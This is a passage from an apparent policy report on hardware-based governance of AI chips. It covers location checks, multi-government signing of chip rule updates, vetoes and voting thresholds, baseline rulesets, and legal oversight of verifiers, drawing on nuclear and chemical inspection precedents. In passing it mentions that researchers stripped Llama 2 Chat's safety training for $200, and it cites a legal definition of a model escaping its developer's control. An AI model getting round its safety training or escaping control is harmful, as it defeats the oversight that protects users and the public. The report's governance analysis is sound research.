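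Many security researchers share the general concern. In 1997 Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and other leading computer scientists warned in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that government access to encryption keys would make systems less secure and more expensive. Researchers who study AI hardware tend to view location checks more favourably, which don't require anyone to hold the keys to users' data. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that modern AI chips can already prove their identity cryptographically, which is the main feature a delay-based check needs.

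### Trusting a chip that another country designed

Nvidia cannot easily prove that the H20 has no backdoor, because even dismantling an advanced chip does not reveal everything about it. Past suspicions of American technology have sometimes been right and sometimes wrong. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention two US encryption standards that people suspected the NSA of weakening.

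The first was DES, which the government adopted in 1977 after unexplained changes to its internal tables. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of its designers at IBM, disclosed that the design of the tables protected DES against a kind of attack not publicly known in 1977. Critics were right, however, that its key was too short. The second was Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that the US standards agency approved in 2006. Researchers showed in 2007 that its designer could have kept a secret number that made the output predictable. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the designer had done so, and the agency withdrew the method in 2014.

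Experts needed years to resolve the doubts about both standards, even though the standards were public. A commercial AI chip would be harder to examine if its maker keeps the design as a trade secret. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries could review a security design together and require a justification for each choice, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. They expect that very suspicious states might accept only a new design they had helped create.

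Examining a chip would not show what its maker might do later, because a software update could add a function that was absent at purchase. The United States has reasoned similarly about Huawei's telephone networks. American officials argued that China could compel the company to help its intelligence services, without waiting for public proof that it had done so. Both governments are therefore judging who could give the manufacturer orders as well as what is in the equipment.

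Distrust also affects countries outside the dispute. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) is by a former congressman who voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and he fears that the same will happen with AI chips. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Those sales cannot show the effect of location checks, because Congress had not yet required them. They followed years of US export bans and China's efforts to steer buyers away from Nvidia.

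Supporters of the Act expect location checks to help some importing countries. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable location reports could remove the need to extend export bans to countries that smugglers ship through. The June amendment would have Commerce recommend looser rules for chips with approved mechanisms. A data centre in Malaysia might accept tracking in return for easier access to the best chips.

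China has no such incentive, because the Act is meant to keep those chips out of the country. The checks would also be one-sided, since Washington would monitor American chips abroad but give other governments no access to chips in the United States. China's objections are therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept location checks under an agreement that let it help design the equipment and check chips in the United States in return.

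## Shared control over changes to the rules

Even if rival states designed a chip together, one of them could take control of it through the software updates. To prevent this, FlexHEG proposals would have each device reject any change to its ruleset that lacks signatures from several governments. The full system remains a proposal. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) mentions an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. The researchers present it as a starting point for others and do not expect it to meet all their security requirements.

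### How a device checks who approved an update

Phones already reject updates that lack their manufacturer's signature. Shared control extends this check to several signers. *Governable AI* (2025), a separate proposal for enforcing rules on AI, describes a procedure in which any M of N authorised people could approve new rules. Each signer would use a private key, kept on a small plug-in device, to sign a hash of the new rules. The rules could then be sent by any route, because the receiving machine would detect any change to them.

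*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a flexHEG device would check an update. The device holds a list of authorised signers and their public keys. It skips signatures from unknown or repeated signers, tests the rest, and accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid ones. Skipping repeats stops one government from being counted more than once. The signatures should resist future quantum computers, since anyone who could forge them could approve an update without any government's consent.

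ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, already uses a similar system. At least three of seven volunteers must take part to unlock the hardware holding the domain-name system's master key, and each session normally produces three months of signatures. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed a session by several days, but this did no harm because the signatures in use had weeks left to run. Unlike these volunteers, who have no reason to want the domain-name system to stop, a government might well want to stop a rival's AI chips.

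### Approval, expiry and extension

In the basic scheme that Aarne and Petrie propose, each device would receive the approvers' public keys during assembly and accept a new ruleset only if every approver had signed it. If the approvers were the United States, China, the European Union, India and a bloc of smaller countries, four of them could not impose a rule that slowed the fifth's preferred type of chip. But unanimity would not protect people whom all five wanted to control, such as the users of a model that generated criticism of all five.

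Unanimity also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules are. If four governments want to limit the size of training runs and the fifth refuses, there is no limit. Adding approvers makes agreement less likely. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of supporting a sensible rule, three approvers would all agree about 73 per cent of the time, five about 59 per cent and ten about 35 per cent. Real governments influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

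A new rule achieves little if chip owners can keep using the old one. Each version of the software would therefore expire, perhaps three months after its release, and a clock inside the device would then lock the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of about a month for the earliest versions, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly, and longer lifetimes once the software was stable. The approvers might have to shorten them again if AI began to advance very fast. An owner could still ignore a new restriction until the current version expired, which might be two months away.

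Expiry also gives each approver a way to threaten the rest. One of the five could refuse to sign any new version until the others shared their best models with it. If the others kept refusing, the old version would expire and AI chips around the world would lock. The government making the threat would normally lose the use of its own chips too, unless it had secretly freed them from the rules.

To weaken such threats, the scheme would let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version, though changing the rules would still require all five. An extension could not add a restriction, because it would apply only to rules that all five had already signed.

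Approvers could also abuse extensions. For example, all five might sign a stricter version because of new evidence of a danger. If an extension needs only one signature, one government could then secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres. The devices there could not detect that a stricter version exists, so they would allow work that has stopped everywhere else.

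### How many signatures an extension should need

Let *N* be the number of approvers and *m* the number of signatures needed to extend the old rules. Any *m* approvers can then extend them in secret and, by the same arithmetic as for licences, any *N* − *m* + 1 can block an extension. Any approver can already veto a new version, so a group of this size can leave every device with no valid rules at all. With five approvers, the choices include:

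| Signatures needed to extend (*m*) | Approvers needed to keep the old rules secretly (*m*) | Approvers needed to lock every device (*N* − *m* + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 (so no approver is deceived) | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to *N* + 1, so each additional required signature makes secret extensions harder and hostage-taking easier. A majority rule is the best compromise if both abuses are equally bad, since each then requires three of the five governments to collude. This protection is weaker if some approvers are close allies, because three allies among the five could extend the old rules for themselves or threaten to lock everyone's chips.

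Smaller groups of approvers have less room for compromise. Aarne and Petrie point out that with three approvers and a majority rule, two could make demands of the third by threatening to block an extension. With two approvers, as with licences, there is no middle option between requiring one approval and requiring both, so an agreement between only the United States and China would have to tolerate one of the two abuses or prevent it in some other way.

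However, a secret extension is more tempting than a lockout. Governments that lock every device usually suffer along with everyone else, and their action is visible to everyone, whereas those that secretly extend a deadline lose nothing unless someone finds out. This is a reason to require more than a majority for extensions, provided that a lockout would not also shut down hospitals or other essential services.

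Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting that a group of approvers could hold the system hostage. The group could use this power to demand a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules. One could even argue that AI development that affects all humanity should require the consent of every major power. They think this would be more feasible if the veto covered only chips used for research and development, while chips running finished models followed a baseline ruleset. But a government could use the same veto to demand money or territory, and the device could not detect the government's motives.

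### Votes, vetoes and smaller states

The main alternative to unanimity is voting, where a new rule needs *k* of the *n* total votes. Some states could have more votes than others, and even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote of its own.

If a rule needs *k* of *n* votes to pass, a state needs at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block it alone, which leaves the others with fewer than *k*. For example, when 75 of 100 votes are required, a state needs 26 to block a rule, because with 25 the other states would still have enough to pass it. Aarne and Petrie give the blocking share as *n* − *k*, which is one vote too few.

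If a major state held less than this share, the others could pass a rule that slowed a type of chip or model used mainly in that state, perhaps because of a political dispute or to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie know of no clear mechanism that would guarantee neutral rules. They therefore expect major states to demand enough votes for a veto, which would effectively make those states approvers.

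The International Monetary Fund already gives one country a veto in this way. Its most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States holds about 16.5 per cent. A reform that the Fund's governors approved in 2010 took effect only in 2016, because the US Congress did not consent until December 2015. The US government had supported the reform, so a veto can cause long delays even when the government holding it wants to go ahead. A five-year delay to rules on AI would be much more serious.

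Smaller states could reasonably object to a system built around these vetoes. If a rule needs 75 of 100 votes and three major powers hold 26 each, those three have 78 votes and can pass anything they agree on. The remaining countries have 22 votes, too few to block anything. Raising the threshold to 81 would reduce the blocking share to 20. If the three powers then held 20 votes each, they would need at least 21 of the other 40 to pass a rule. This would give smaller countries real influence but make it harder for the world to respond to a new danger.

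Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as a single approver, which would give them a reason to join. The bloc would need its own method of deciding when to sign. A country outvoted within the bloc would still have to follow the rule on its own chips.

There is also a case for denying major states a veto, because a large majority could then restrain a country using AI to gain dangerous power over the rest. Governments might accept such a system if none knew whether it would be the one restrained. That uncertainty is hard to imagine today because the United States and China both know they are leading developers and likely targets. They could also refuse to join, and an agreement without them would not cover much of the world's most advanced AI work.

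### Changing the list of approvers

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a design in which an update could change the rules for approving later updates, by altering the list of signers or the number of signatures needed. Some flexibility is necessary because new states may join and an existing signer may need to replace a stolen key.

This flexibility could let a temporary majority make its power permanent. If a device recognises seven governments as signers and requires five signatures for any update, five of them could sign an update that removes the other two and lowers the requirement to three. Any three of the remaining five could then write rules for everyone's chips, and the two removed governments would have no vote to reverse the change.

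Designers could prevent this by requiring different levels of agreement for different changes. The same work suggests requiring a supermajority to update the whole system and a smaller majority to change a setting within a fixed range. Changes to the list of signers could need unanimity. Designers would also need to choose the range for each setting carefully, because a change to a seemingly minor technical setting, such as a hundredfold cut to the limit on training size, could stop a rival's most important project.

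If changes require unanimous approval, someone who destroyed every copy of one approver's key would leave the others unable to change the rules or approve a replacement key. A majority could keep extending the existing version but could never correct its faults. Petrie and colleagues list stolen and deleted keys, faulty updates and changes to the set of signers among the problems that still need research.

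### Catching secret signatures

To prevent secret extensions, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a separate flexHEG device. The device would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed, keep a record, and refuse to sign two versions whose lifetimes conflicted. A government that had signed a stricter version for July could not then secretly extend the old one through July.

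Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The method fails if an unrestricted copy of the key exists elsewhere. As with licences, it is hard to prove that an approver did *not* sign something. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that such proof would probably require evidence from every device containing the approver's key, so rivals would have to know about every backup. A strict ban on conflicting lifetimes could also delay urgent repairs, because the signing device might refuse to approve a corrected version until the faulty one had expired.

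Another remedy is for each chip to prove which version it has installed. This is useful only if the owner cannot go back to the old version after giving the proof. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a common defence: a counter inside the chip records the oldest version it may run. The counter can only go up, so once the owner has raised it, the chip rejects earlier versions.

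Such proofs would expose a secret extension on any chip that inspectors knew about, but not on chips that a government falsely claimed to have lost. A state could also delay installing a stricter version until its rivals had done so, and would then be the only one able to break the new rule until its old version expired. Because of the counter, honest owners could not simply go back to the version that worked if an update turned out to be faulty. Petrie and colleagues say that more work could identify ways to recover from a bad update without weakening security.

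### A bill of rights for computation

None of these measures limits how harsh a properly approved rule could be, but a baseline ruleset would. Aarne and Petrie compare such a ruleset to a "bill of rights". Petrie and colleagues proposed one in 2024 because compulsory updates might otherwise force users to accept increasingly intrusive rules. In their example, a chip could always return to a permanent version that only limited the size of clusters.

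This would reduce several of the other dangers. If negotiations failed and the current rules expired, chips would return to the baseline instead of locking, so the scheme might not need extensions. A state that lost a vote could also fall back on the baseline, although Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research.

A baseline protects users only if nobody can take it away, but then nobody can force them to accept repairs to it either. If engineers discovered a way to link many permitted small clusters into one large, forbidden cluster, owners exploiting this flaw would have no reason to install a correction. The device would also have to measure the cluster's size and external connections correctly from the beginning.

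Choosing the right limit is hard as well. A generous baseline would permit dangerous work, while a very restrictive one would give users little protection. The right level would also change as developers learned to do more with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a cluster permitted today could do work in five years that now takes 32 times as much computing.

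Permanently approving a model carries a similar risk, because people may discover its dangers long after its release. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* adds that a state with the power to approve its own models could undermine the international rules. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a baseline would be very hard to include in early devices, though engineers might be able to add it later. The first devices would therefore probably lack this protection, and their users would have the least experience of how governments behaved.

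### Rules about future rules

The researcher David Dalrymple, who developed the original idea of flexHEGs, wanted each ruleset to restrict the ones that came after it. For example, a ruleset could forbid any later update that made chips report to the authorities. If these restrictions were reliable, states might not need a veto, because even a hostile majority could not pass the rules they feared most.

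*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* judges this infeasible for early devices. Engineers would have to create a formal language for writing rules and use it to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" exactly. The language would need to be flexible enough to express rules nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to work out what each rule would do. A permanent layer of software would have to enforce the definitions, and any mistake in that software could not be fixed.

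Fairness would be especially hard to define. A limit on the memory attached to each chip might formally apply to every country equally but harm only the one whose chips had unusually large memories. The device could not easily detect whether the approvers wanted the limit for safety or to hold that country back. The approvers might also choose not to restrict their own future powers, even if the technology allowed them to.

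A simpler restriction would let rules become looser but never stricter. Designers could achieve this without a formal language by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Nobody could then use an update to add surveillance or a new off-switch. But governments also could not tighten the rules when they learned of a new danger, or force owners to fix a flaw that let forbidden work through.

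One-way loosening therefore makes sense only if the rules start very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major incident that convinces governments of the danger but leaves them unsure of its extent. New chips might then block all computing jobs above a moderate size, and the approvers would gradually add exceptions for work they considered safe. Most existing chips would still be unrestricted, so the new ones might go first to data centres running approved models.

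If the rules started with a broad ban, governments could abuse the exceptions instead. If every exception needed unanimous approval, one government could keep a rival's harmless research under the ban by declining to sign. Better algorithms might also make computing jobs below the original size limit dangerous, and by then it would be too late to lower the limit.

States could avoid an outside rule-making body by using what *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls binding commitments. A chip owner would voluntarily lock its devices to a ruleset for a fixed period and prove to others that it had done so. Even the owner could not remove the ruleset during that period. Two rivals could start with a small share of their chips and add more as each matched the other's commitment. They could also agree to renew each commitment well before it expired, so that a failure to renew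 would give the other side some warning.

Binding commitments protect a state from rules it never accepted, but they cannot compel a state that refuses to commit. The same work suggests that early devices could best protect users' privacy if they verified claims, and perhaps supported binding commitments, but had no mechanism for forced updates. Governments would then need diplomacy or sanctions to deal with a state that rejected a necessary rule.

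### Joint permission for large training runs

Sastry and colleagues also consider shared control over individual training runs, rather than over a ruleset that applies to everyone who uses the chips. Several parties would have to approve a run, and the chips would start it only if it carried a cryptographic signature from each of them. Within one country, the signers could include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think that only extreme scenarios might justify it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives it the lowest of four feasibility ratings and reports that no prototype exists.

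Sastry and colleagues again cite the locks on nuclear weapons, known as permissive action links, as a precedent. These locks reduce the risk from one person's mistake or malice, but the people who operate them normally serve the same government. A closer precedent is the American Thor missiles that Britain hosted from 1959 to 1963, which could be launched only if an officer from each country turned a key. Britain and the United States were allies, so even this arrangement is weak evidence about whether rivals could share control of commercial research.

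Joint permission would prevent a single developer from taking a risk on everyone else's behalf. But Sastry and colleagues warn that it could also give each party with a veto enormous power. Vetoes in other policy areas have sometimes blocked desirable changes, including progress towards the goals they were meant to serve. If five governments each had a veto over large training runs, any one of them could stop a leading company's next model, even if the other four thought it was safe.

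A veto over individual training runs would be easier to abuse than a veto over a ruleset. An approver that blocks a new rule usually remains bound by the old one, like everyone else, but a government that blocks a foreign company's training run may suffer no harm and could help its own companies. Each new run would also give it another chance to demand something in return for approval. Requiring only *k* of *n* signatures would reduce each signer's power, but it would also let *k* friendly governments approve a dangerous project.

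The signers would need enough information to judge the risk. A developer might have to disclose its methods or data to the governments of its competitors, so Sastry and colleagues say any agreement would have to define very carefully what the signers could see. A zero-knowledge proof might show that the run would stay below a certain size, but the signers could still disagree about whether a run of that size was safe.

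*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists other unresolved questions, including how to manage keys, who should choose the signers, how much delay approvals would cause, and what should happen when a signer does not respond. If silence counted as refusal, a government could block a run without giving a reason. If it counted as consent, a developer could benefit from an attack that stopped the request from reaching the signers. Large training runs also stop and restart when equipment fails. If each restart needed new signatures, a government could approve a run and then halt it months later, after the developer had spent most of the money.

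## Legal limits and oversight of the verifier

Requiring several governments to approve a rule does not control what each of them does at home with the information and powers that verification gives it. A joint inspectorate could also stray from its task. Law can limit both, provided that courts or other independent bodies can make officials obey it. Sastry and colleagues recommend five guardrails for governments that use compute to regulate AI. They are advice to policymakers, and each would rule out certain abuses:

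| Guardrail | What it would forbid |
|---|---|
| Exclude small-scale and non-AI computing | Monitoring or locking phones, home computers, ordinary servers and small AI clusters |
| Use privacy-preserving practices and technology | Collecting personal or commercial data that a check does not need, or storing it carelessly |
| Control compute only where prevention is justified | Using chip controls against harms that fines or lawsuits could deal with afterwards |
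| Review the controls regularly | Leaving a threshold or a list of controlled chips unexamined for more than a year |
| Add substantive and procedural safeguards | Open-ended powers, and decisions that no court or independent official can examine |

Governments often prefer to penalise harm after it happens, because a control that acts beforehand also burdens people who would have done nothing wrong. Sastry and colleagues would limit preventive controls to cases where the harm could be so large that nobody could pay for it afterwards. An engineered pandemic would qualify, but defamation or copyright infringement would not, even if an official found it convenient to block the chips involved.

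They add that risks to national security often qualify too. This is a weak point because governments that silence critics commonly say they are protecting national security. A precise definition would leave less room for abuse. The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* of July 2026 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. An official would struggle to fit political criticism into that definition.

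### Which computers the rules would cover

Limiting verification to large-scale AI computing would not affect most people's computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. There seems to be no comparable estimate for a later year. The share has probably risen, because companies have built many more AI data centres since then, but even a hundredfold increase would bring the share of all chips to only about one in 4,000. However, these figures do not measure how many people's chatbot conversations the chips process.

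Lawmakers often define large-scale AI by the number of operations used to train a model. The Illinois law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that renting enough computing for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, but their stated assumptions imply a cost of over $520 million. Chips running at 30 per cent of their peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second would need about 94 million chip-hours, at $5.60 each. The $100 million matches a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, their figure for GPT-4. At either price, no ordinary university laboratory or start-up would reach the threshold.

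Small-scale computing can still be dangerous, which gives governments a reason to make exceptions. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, needed fewer than 10²³ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, therefore set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. Researchers also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Each such discovery is an argument for covering smaller computers, and a government that acted on all of them would end up monitoring the laboratories and hobbyists that the first guardrail is meant to protect.

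### How a threshold can creep downwards

Better algorithms create steady pressure in the same direction, because developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), researchers associated with the institute Epoch AI estimated that the requirement for language models halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. Suppose a government wants to go on covering every model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the threshold after *t* years must be

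10²⁶ / 3ᵗ

After four years the threshold must be 81 times lower, at about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At the 2024 rental price, that run would cost about $6.5 million, which many start-ups could afford. After eight years the threshold would be 6,561 times lower and the cost about $80,000. Cheaper chips would reduce both costs further. A law written for a few giant companies would then cover thousands of small organisations, even though the government's aim had not changed.

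Leaving the threshold at 10²⁶ operations slows this expansion but doesn't stop it. If the price of computing fell by 30 per cent a year, a run that cost $520 million would cost about $125 million four years later, so more developers would reach the threshold. The law would also begin to exclude models that were as capable as today's best but needed less computing to train.

A third option is to cover only the largest projects of the day. Sastry and colleagues point out that the computing needed for a fixed level of ability falls over time, while the amount needed to build the most capable model rises. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, a threshold that tracked them would rise 256-fold in four years, to more than 20,000 times the level of one that had tracked the falling requirement for a fixed ability. The threshold that Baker and colleagues use, thousands of high-end chips,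 would also rise as chips improved. They note that verifiers might need to cover only clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, because leading developers were already approaching that scale in 2025.

Verifying only the most advanced models limits intrusive checks to a handful of developers, but the checks on each model end once newer models overtake it. Four years after governments considered a model too dangerous to leave unchecked, a small company might be able to build its equal without any verifier watching. Sastry and colleagues accept this. They see control of compute as a way to delay the spread of a dangerous ability, and want society to use the delay to build defences with the help of the most powerful models. This plan works only if good defences are possible, and they leave open whether future AI will favour attackers or defenders.

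Splitting a training run among many sites could also make it harder to limit verification to large data centres. To test their proposals against a pessimistic case, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification would then have to cover small data centres as well. Baker and colleagues suggest counting all the chips that one organisation controls as a single cluster, wherever they are. That would keep independent small users outside the rules, but verifiers would need to know who controlled each site.

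Legislators could make it harder to expand the verifier's scope. For example, a statute could let a regulator raise the monitoring threshold on its own but require a vote of the legislature to lower it. The vote would be slow in an emergency, but it would also force a government to explain in public why it wanted to monitor more people.

### Writing limits into law

Sastry and colleagues want safeguards written into statute where possible, because an agency can change its own policy more easily than it can get a statute changed. Substantive safeguards would limit the types of control a regulator can impose, the information it can request and the organisations it can regulate. Procedural safeguards would include judicial review, inspectors general, whistleblower protection, public reports, advisory boards and public comment on new rules. They only outline these safeguards, but experience in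 other fields suggests how each might work and fail.

A purpose limit states what officials may do with verification data and forbids other uses. Without one, an AI inspectorate could pass a list of data-centre customers to the tax or immigration authorities. The 1998 US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention applies a practical version of this safeguard by barring employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from accompanying international inspectors into chemical plants. A company can therefore admit the inspectors without also admitting two domestic regulators who might look for other offences.

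A later law can remove a legal limit on the verifier. Americans who answered the 1940 census were legally promised confidentiality, but Congress suspended that protection in 1942. The researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Officials could not have misused answers that the bureau had never collected or had already destroyed. This is a reason to use AI verification methods that reveal only a pass or fail, and to set short deadlines for deleting records.

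How well a law limits data requests depends heavily on its wording. After the September 2001 attacks, US law let the government demand business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court accepted that almost all Americans' phone records were relevant, and from 2006 it repeatedly renewed an order to collect them. The public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had not authorised the programme. An AI law could avoid a broad word like "relevant" by listing the permitted data, such as the number of chips and the size of a training run, and by excluding the content of users' conversations.

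The phone-records case also shows how judicial review can fail when the judge hears only one side. The government argued in secret, and nobody represented the people whose records it wanted. Sastry and colleagues suggest placing consumer advocates inside the regulator. These advocates would need clearance to see secret requests and a right to challenge them in court, since a chatbot's users will not know a request exists.

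The 1998 law requires the government to obtain a warrant before searching a plant whose owner refuses to admit inspectors. A law on chip locks could similarly require a court order before an official withheld an operating licence. In an emergency, the official might impose a pause of a few days, which would end automatically unless a judge extended it. The automatic ending would put the burden of going to court on the government and spare the owner a long shutdown while waiting for a ruling.

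Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside their own agencies, and in the United States they report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. An inspector general assigned to an AI verifier could check who had opened confidential files and whether the verifier's inspectors had treated similar companies alike. This protection depends on the inspector general's job security. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight officials who had sued.

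The verifier's employees may notice misuse before any outside overseer does. A technician might learn that a colleague was copying model weights for an intelligence service, or that a supervisor had ordered a test for political material. Most AI whistleblower rules protect people who report a developer, but these employees would be reporting the verifier. They would need a lawful way to disclose secret information to someone outside their chain of command.

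Public reports and regular reviews help reveal gradual changes that no single complaint would expose. A verifier could publish how many data requests it made, how many a court rejected and how often it paused computing, without revealing any company's secrets. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing controls at least once a year, including the methods for detecting violations and whether the controls achieve their purpose. They compare this with the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which must review its list at least every two years. A yearly review can loosen or tighten controls, so it protects the public only if someone outside the verifier takes part.

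### Oversight of nuclear and chemical inspectors

Two international bodies have long experience of inspecting states under legal limits. The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Both employ their own inspectors, whereas UNSCOM in Iraq relied largely on staff lent by governments. The IAEA's statute and model safeguards agreement, and the convention with its annexes, set these limits:

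| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs it | A board of 35 states, 13 of them chosen largely for their nuclear technology | A council of 41 states, with seats divided among regions |
| Who can refuse an inspector | The inspected state, at any time | The inspected state, but not once it has received notice of an inspection |
| How it protects secrets | It requests the minimum data, and sensitive designs can stay on site | It requests the minimum data, and staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave |
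| What follows a violation | The board reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly | Member states can suspend the violator's rights, and refer grave cases to the UN |

A right to refuse inspectors lets a state exclude a suspected spy, but a violator can also use it to keep out the most capable staff. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said this removed about a third of its core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran, and acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. The OPCW's rule is a better model for AI. A state can object to a listed inspector in advance, before it knows who will come or when, but it cannot remove someone from a team already on its way.

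The Chemical Weapons Convention protects states from malicious accusations. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state, but the convention's Executive Council has 12 hours to block a demand it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Blocking it takes three-quarters of all 41 council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the council later finds that the accuser abused this right, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs. An AI agreement could use a similar penalty to discourage a state from repeatedly demanding checks of a rival's most advanced laboratory. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the procedure is untested.

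During a challenge inspection, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Nuclear inspectors have accepted similar limits. In 2004 Brazil wanted to hide the design of its uranium centrifuges at Resende, and the IAEA agreed to check the plant with much of the equipment out of view. These measures work because an inspector can sample a chemical or measure uranium without reading the host's files. In an AI inspection, the inspector needs to check the files and computers themselves, so legal protection of secrets would have to rely on technical methods, such as confidential computing, much more than it does in chemical inspections.

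The chemical convention also leaves the victim of a leak with little chance of compensation. It has a commission to settle disputes over confidentiality, but states that the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. A chemical company may be able to tolerate that risk, but an AI developer might lose an asset worth billions of dollars if its model weights leaked, so it would probably demand insurance or a compensation fund before admitting inspectors.

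Neither the IAEA's board nor the UN Security Council can punish a state the way a chip lock could. The board only votes on whether to report a violation, and any of five powers can veto action by the Council. Separating inspection from punishment prevents inspectors from coercing a state directly, but it also allows a powerful violator to escape punishment, and it does not make findings harmless. On 12 June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Israel had prepared the attack well beforehand, so the vote is unlikely to have caused it. Iran nevertheless accused the agency of paving the way for the attack, and soon suspended cooperation.

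Powerful members can also pressure the verifier. In April 2002 the United States led a campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general. Member states removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The following year an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return to the post. The head of an AI inspectorate would need stronger protection, for example a fixed term that only an independent tribunal could end early. The inspectorate would also need funds that no single member could withhold.

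National law can also weaken an international safeguard. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse any inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no state such a right. If every party to an AI agreement passed a similar law, each could keep inspectors out of the data centres that its rivals most wanted to check.

### Independent AI audits in Illinois and California

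American states have begun to write rules for a more modest kind of verifier, the private auditor. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. The Illinois law also requires an annual independent audit, which the other two states' laws do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

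A law passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires each large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and an auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payments may not depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the audit staff, but the law does not stop an auditor from joining the developer afterwards.

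The law gives developers considerable protection against spying. The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can make any redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it explains the type of redaction and the reason.

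State officials can ask to see the report, but they too receive it with any permitted redactions. A company would therefore have little to fear from a dishonest official, but the redactions could also hide an important finding from officials. The law does not appoint an independent person to review the redactions, though doing so would help guard against both dishonest officials and hidden findings.

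Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency and to the attorney general. Either office can pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law exempts the reports from public records requests but does not restrict how recipients may use them, so it protects secrets from competitors and journalists better than it protects developers from other parts of government.

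Auditors report their findings but cannot impose penalties. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An audit cannot be used to shut down a model automatically. From 2027, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. The agency can prescribe what information the statement contains, and a future official might interpret that power too broadly. However, the daily penalty for failing to file is only $1,000, and the law gives the agency no power to reject a complete statement because it dislikes the developer.

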